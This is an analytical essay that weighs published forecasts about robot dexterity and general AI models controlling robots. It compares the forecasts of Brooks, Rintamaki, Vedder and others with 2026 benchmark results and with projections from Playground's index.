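The prediction about mathematics has held up badly. During 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems, whose solutions could not have been in the training data. Ruthenis had made an explicit exception, writing that solved mathematics "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics isn't finished, but events have come much closer to his exception than to his forecast. In coding, agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

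Ruthenis expected "meaningless benchmark jumps" from GPT-6. He wasn't writing about robots, but his view can be tested on them. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 at controlling robots through the same interface, and its successor then doubled the success rate on XDOF's 16 real tasks, as 量子位 reported. It is hard to call that improvement meaningless, because the tasks were physical and a person marked the failures.

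Ruthenis's point about easy checking does apply to robots. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. It is also easy to see whether a plate is in the rack, but a robot needs minutes for each attempt. This is a reason to expect robots to improve more slowly than mathematics programs, but not to expect them to stop improving. Ruthenis also predicted that models would fail outside the settings they had practised in, which is still a fair description of many robots.

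### Planning, continual learning and data efficiency

Other sceptics accept that the models keep improving but think this kind of network lacks something that scale won't supply. They usually mention planning, continual learning (learning after training ends) and data efficiency (learning from few examples). A commenter on an internet forum estimates that 60–70% of the researchers they had talked to at conferences, in geometric deep learning and neighbouring fields, share such doubts. If that is right, some of the people most committed to the forecast's claim about network design reject its claim about compute.

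This is weak evidence, since it is one person's impression of some conversations. A former researcher in the field replied that people who design special architectures have a strong incentive to believe that intelligence requires them. The technical reasons deserve more weight, and one can check them separately in the case of manipulation.

Planning looks like the smallest problem. The roboticist Benjie Holson, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, says that listing the steps for making tea is easy, while picking up the teapot and filling it is hard. Even robot companies that compete with Astra agree that it plans well.

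Remembering a long job is more difficult. Understanding AI (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember up to 15 minutes of work by compressing its observations into text. Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, is happy to build skills lasting five to ten minutes and leave longer plans to the general AI companies. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so cleanly from carrying out the steps, because people often change their plan when they learn something halfway through a step. For example, a cook who finds the frying pan dirty has to wash it before continuing, but a planner that receives only "step failed" from the robot's policy may not work out why.

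A lack of continual learning causes practical problems. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse that needed about five minutes of training for every new item. But there are ways around this. In Artificial Analysis' humanoid test, GPT-6.2 Astra kept only its own notes and code from practice, yet it succeeded in most of the new scenes. The result doesn't show how much the notes helped, but it shows that a model with fixed parameters can do useful things in a scene it has never encountered.

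Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, far more than a child would need. However, the number of examples depends heavily on what the model has already learned. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports that a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, given the same task data, succeeded at none of the tasks, while the pretrained robot model succeeded about half the time. In August 2026 Generalist AI announced a model that it said could learn a new task from one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. Both companies were describing their own products. If the claims hold up, robots will still need vast amounts of data in total, but not for each new task, and the cost per task is what matters to a customer.

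### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His present company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why anyone would bother when humanoids are coming, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He also has about 50 years of experience in the field. In September 2025, Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argued roughly as follows:

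1. Deep learning succeeded with speech, images and language because engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. Speech programs, for example, cut the sound into short frames and split each frame into frequency bands.
2. Much of this preparation came from older technology for recording sounds, pictures and words and sending them to other people.
3. No such technology exists for touch. People have no established way to record a touch, store it and replay it.
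4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So companies that train robots on video of human hands are collecting the wrong data, and collecting more of it won't produce dexterity.

He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Brooks's image example for step 1 is the convolutional network, which recognises a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This built-in symmetry under shifts is probably the greatest success of geometric deep learning, so his first step counts in favour of the forecast's claim about design. But many recent vision networks are transformers, which build in much less of this structure and learn the rest from data. Brehmer and colleagues found the same trade-off in their physics problem, where an ordinary network could make up for missing symmetry with more compute. Careful preparation may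 bring success sooner without being strictly necessary.

For step 4, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. She then tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

She does light the match, though. A robot that took four times as long as a person would be well within the range of today's machines, and its slowness would be a problem only in some jobs. She had also learned the skill with working fingertips. One of Brooks's readers objected that a system trained without touch from the start might learn to rely on other signals, which a person who suddenly loses touch cannot do.

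Another reader brought up a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. His example was reaching into a bag's inner pocket, recognising several objects there without looking, and pulling out the right one. When a third reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks made his claim much easier to test by replying that speed was not his point and that current approaches would not learn the tasks at all.

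Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. A policy converts the latest sensor readings into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Newer systems in which a language model plans and a fast policy moves the arm are somewhat closer to his description of people, but they still lack touch sensing.

### Tasks done without force sensors

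In the same essay, Brooks cited 15 household tasks that Holson, then his colleague at Robust AI, had proposed that month as a "Humanoid Olympics". They included using a key, cleaning a greasy pan and hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more.

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of the tasks, or eleven counting an orange that a robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules. That probably explains why Understanding AI gives the total as ten and Scientific American as eleven. The robots had no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had thought the key and the peanut butter sandwich would require them, and that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

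He attributes this to a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, which lets the network estimate forces from how things deform. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera records the knife bending and the bread being squashed. So even if dexterity requires information about force, as Brooks says in step 4, it doesn't follow that cameras are the wrong source of data. The conclusion in step 5 follows only if force has no visible effects, which is false for many tasks.

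It is true for some tasks. A wrist camera can't see inside a dark pocket, and no task on Physical Intelligence's list required the robot to identify an object by feel. The robots were also unreliable, and Understanding AI notes that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. 机器之心 similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra could put a block in a bowl but usually failed to press a puzzle piece into its recess.

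Physical Intelligence's robot could not do two of Holson's hardest tasks because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. Neither problem had anything to do with touch. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them.

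Brooks's strong claim, that robots trained on vision would not learn such tasks at all, has therefore turned out to be wrong for most of the list he cited. A weaker claim is still plausible: that robots will need touch for high reliability, human speed and work on things they can't see. Nobody has yet settled this by comparing the same policy with and without good touch sensors over thousands of attempts.

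Holson, who has since moved to OpenAI, used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six. He left a large margin in his estimate because a demonstration may fail when the table, lighting or sock changes, and each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. He also remembers that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

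### Ninety percent by the end of 2026

The boldest dated forecast comes from Jacob Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, written around the start of 2026. He believed that manipulation "could be" as fast as a person and at least 90% reliable in general use by the end of the year, mainly because robotics has many separate things to scale. These include simulation, internet video, video filmed by people at work, remote control, feedback from deployed robots and the computing a robot does before it acts. He thought laboratories could increase some of them more than a hundredfold within the year. He scorned companies that relied only on paying operators to record demonstrations, sometimes at more than $100 an hour.

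With less than four weeks left, the forecast has almost certainly failed. The best language model succeeded in 41% of attempts on XDOF's tasks in November, with a wait of about ten seconds before each prediction, and Figure's robots finished 56% of whole tasks in unfamiliar homes. Success rates for some single skills have passed 90%. Cui and colleagues' robot reached that level at picking up unfamiliar objects when it could retry, but picking things up is a small part of manipulation.

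At Sartor and Thompson's median scaling exponent, a hundredfold increase in data cuts failures by a little under two-thirds. A robot that failed half the time would then fail 18% of the time, so even the increase Rintamaki hoped for would not have been enough to reach 90% success. That would have taken about 1,700 times as much data. He could reasonably reply that gains from separate sources add up and that a pooled exponent is weak evidence about methods that didn't exist when the scaling studies were done, but these points make his date a guess.

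He also wrote that the field had no good way to measure general reliability, and it still doesn't. Because of that, and because he wrote only "could be", the forecast could never be clearly judged right or wrong.

### If robots follow language models

Several optimists reason by analogy with language models. In March 2024, Jang, who then led AI at the humanoid company 1X, argued that language models and robotics faced the same engineering problems, so general intelligence should arrive in software and in robots at about the same time. He considered the hardware ready but gave no date. So far software has advanced faster, and models that settle famous conjectures cannot put a plate in a dishwasher. But since September the same models have also led robot benchmarks, so his view looks better now than it did in the summer.

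Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, makes the analogy more exact by dividing the progress of language models into three stages. Developers trained the models on ever more web text from 2019, chose the text more carefully from about 2023, and from 2024 added large amounts of reinforcement learning, which reduced confident mistakes. Vedder places robots somewhere between the first two stages. Robot developers know what worked for language but lack the data, and their robots, like early chatbots, are unreliable because they only imitate.

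Vedder thinks the last big research problem is making reinforcement learning work for robots. He is highly confident that the winning method will copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, let the policy practise there, and return it to the real robot. Practice greatly improved π<sub>0.6</sub> at screws, boxes and laundry, which supports his focus on reinforcement learning. His choice of a simulator is more doubtful, because a policy that learns to insert a plug in a simulator with the wrong friction learns the wrong movement. Language models don't face this problem in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever computer checks it.

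Some early evidence suggests that AI can help build those simulators. 机器之心 describes how the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave GPT-6 Astra camera footage and action data from a real robot. The model calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and estimated its physical properties, producing a simulation that could replay the recorded actions. Vedder's claim depends on whether a policy trained in such a simulation works better on the real robot, and one reconstruction doesn't show that.

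*Android Dreams* follows the analogy much further into the future. In *Android Dreams* (2025), a writer with experience at Tesla's Optimus project and at Dyna predicts that robots run by AI will make up half of world GDP by 2045. The story, told with invented companies, goes like this:

- From 2026 to 2030, robots trained by remote control take over narrow jobs such as sorting packages and folding towels.
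- From 2027 to 2032, humanoids learn harder jobs from video of people, but still need new data for each one.
- In 2029, researchers give AI models a lasting memory that adapts.
- From 2031, video models supply the missing pretraining, and robots reach average human performance at most tasks in new places.

The first stage looks about right, since towels and packages are what paying customers already use learned policies to handle. The scenario seems too slow in one respect. In the early 2030s, its humanoids are still nowhere near working in a new setting without fresh data, but language models in 2026 already attempt unfamiliar tasks on unfamiliar robots, though unreliably.

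Each added detail makes a scenario like this more vivid but less likely. If four independent developments each have a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all four do is about 24%. *Android Dreams* is more useful as an account of which problems have to be solved, and in what order, than as a source for the year 2045.

### Michael's argument after Astra

Michael's essay, written before GPT-6 Astra came out, predicts no date but has held up better than most of the forecasts that do. She argued that general-purpose models might suddenly become useful for robots once they passed some threshold of ability, either by controlling robots directly or by improving how specialised robot models are trained.

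The first route opened within weeks. Williams reports that an OpenAI employee produced the painting of the Golden Gate Bridge that started the excitement, but outside laboratories soon confirmed the general finding with counted trials. Michael had also thought that language models were a long way from operating humanoids. Artificial Analysis's results show that this was too cautious for a simulated humanoid controlled by a coding agent. Her reason for caution was speed, and she was right about that. 机器之心 reports that when Astra directly steered a four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, the robot walked for only about five seconds because the model could not keep up.

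It is less clear whether the strong form of her argument has come true. She suggested that general models might bypass the slow collection of robot data. Vedder states, without citing a source, that OpenAI pretrained Astra on video filmed by people at work and on recordings of remotely controlled robots. If he is right, OpenAI used robot data instead of bypassing it. By contrast, 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers regard robot control in their own models as a by-product of general ability that needs no special training.

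According to 虎嗅网, most people at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialised models to divide the work between them. This reflects many people's views rather than one person's forecast, but the article gives no numbers, and many attendees build specialised models. The article also calls 2027 the decisive year, partly because Sam Altman had promised a humanoid demonstration from OpenAI. OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team a month later, so a date based on corporate announcements may soon change.

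### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them in public, which almost nobody else in robotics does. Most are of the form "no earlier than" a given date. These are his predictions about robots that handle objects or work in homes, with his scores from July 2026.

| Prediction made in 2018 | Earliest date | Brooks's view in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
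| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Open |
| A laboratory robot can get around almost any US home | 2026 | No demonstration yet |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Correct, decided early |
| A laboratory robot carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | 2025 | No plausible demonstration yet |
| Customers use such delivery robots | 2028 | Correct, decided early |

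None of these predictions has failed, and they were much more accurate than the promises robot companies were making. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens early, so Brooks will have been right even if dexterous hands never arrive. His record is therefore good evidence against expecting fast progress, but little evidence about whether home robots will come in 2032 or 2060. He concedes that he has been too optimistic overall.

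He also settled the two 2028 predictions about 18 months early, because the first eight of the ten years had brought no real visible progress. This is also an extrapolation, and it is weaker than it was in July because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six weeks after he made it. Both predictions will probably still come true, though, because a robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed has to be extremely safe.

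His newest prediction is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", although he adds that it may improve markedly. The prediction will be hard to score because he and the optimists might both claim to be right if a robot could fold all of a family's laundry but couldn't button a shirt.

The dates reflect a general view that technology spreads slowly. In August 2026, Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration, that adoption at scale typically takes 20 years or more even for software, and that reshaping the economy takes over 50. He watched a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987, and driverless taxis are still a small share of the cars in San Francisco.

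Sceptics most often cite the precedent of self-driving cars, and it is a good one. Understanding AI recalls that in 2015 the head of Google's project hoped his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. But sceptics can choose examples where progress was slow. Brooks himself was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. A robot's mistake is also less likely to kill someone than a car's, so a company can start selling a laundry robot with a success rate that would be far too low for a car.

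### Extrapolating from three months

The top language model fully finishes one in ten of RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks. In the most precise recent projection, made on 23 November, Playground estimates that this share will reach about nine in ten within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the pace of the last two years.

The gap between these numbers comes from compounding. At the pace since September, the leader's odds in Playground's index would double about ten times in a year, compared with between two and three times at the two-year pace. Both projections roughly fit a rule in which each doubling multiplies the odds of finishing a hard task by 1.5. Under that rule, odds of 1 to 9 (10%) would rise in a year to about 7.5 to 1 (88%) at the fast pace, or about 0.3 to 1 (23%) at the slow pace.

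Very few events account for most of the fast pace. Playground reports that the index leader's odds rose more than ninefold in three months, but the arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top rating by 281 points within eight days in November. Under the rating formula, that is a fivefold increase in odds, so the other eleven weeks or so contributed less than a doubling.

If Playground had done the same calculation in early November, just before those two releases, the doubling time would have been about three months, and the rule above would have given a projection of about 36% for a year later. Two weeks later, the projection was 90%. It depends too much on the date of the calculation to show where robots will be in a year.

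The cause of the jump matters more than the slope for predicting future progress. If the cause is fine-tuning for robots, as Playground believes, the first round may have picked up easy gains that a second round can't repeat. But the fast pace could also last for some time if the laboratories have only just started and have far more robot data and compute to add. Specialised robot models have stayed on the slower trend, so the November jump did not extend to the whole field.

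A model that can complete a benchmark's tasks may still not be useful. XDOF already expects models to saturate its own benchmark before long, and developers can train for tasks they know in advance. Scoring 90% on RoboDojo's hardest tasks would be remarkable, and models would have reached the reliability Rintamaki forecast only about a year late, but on a fixed set of tasks rather than in people's kitchens.

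Playground's projection is for November 2027. If the top model at that point finishes between a quarter and a third of those tasks, the jump in November 2026 will look like a one-time gain on top of the old trend.
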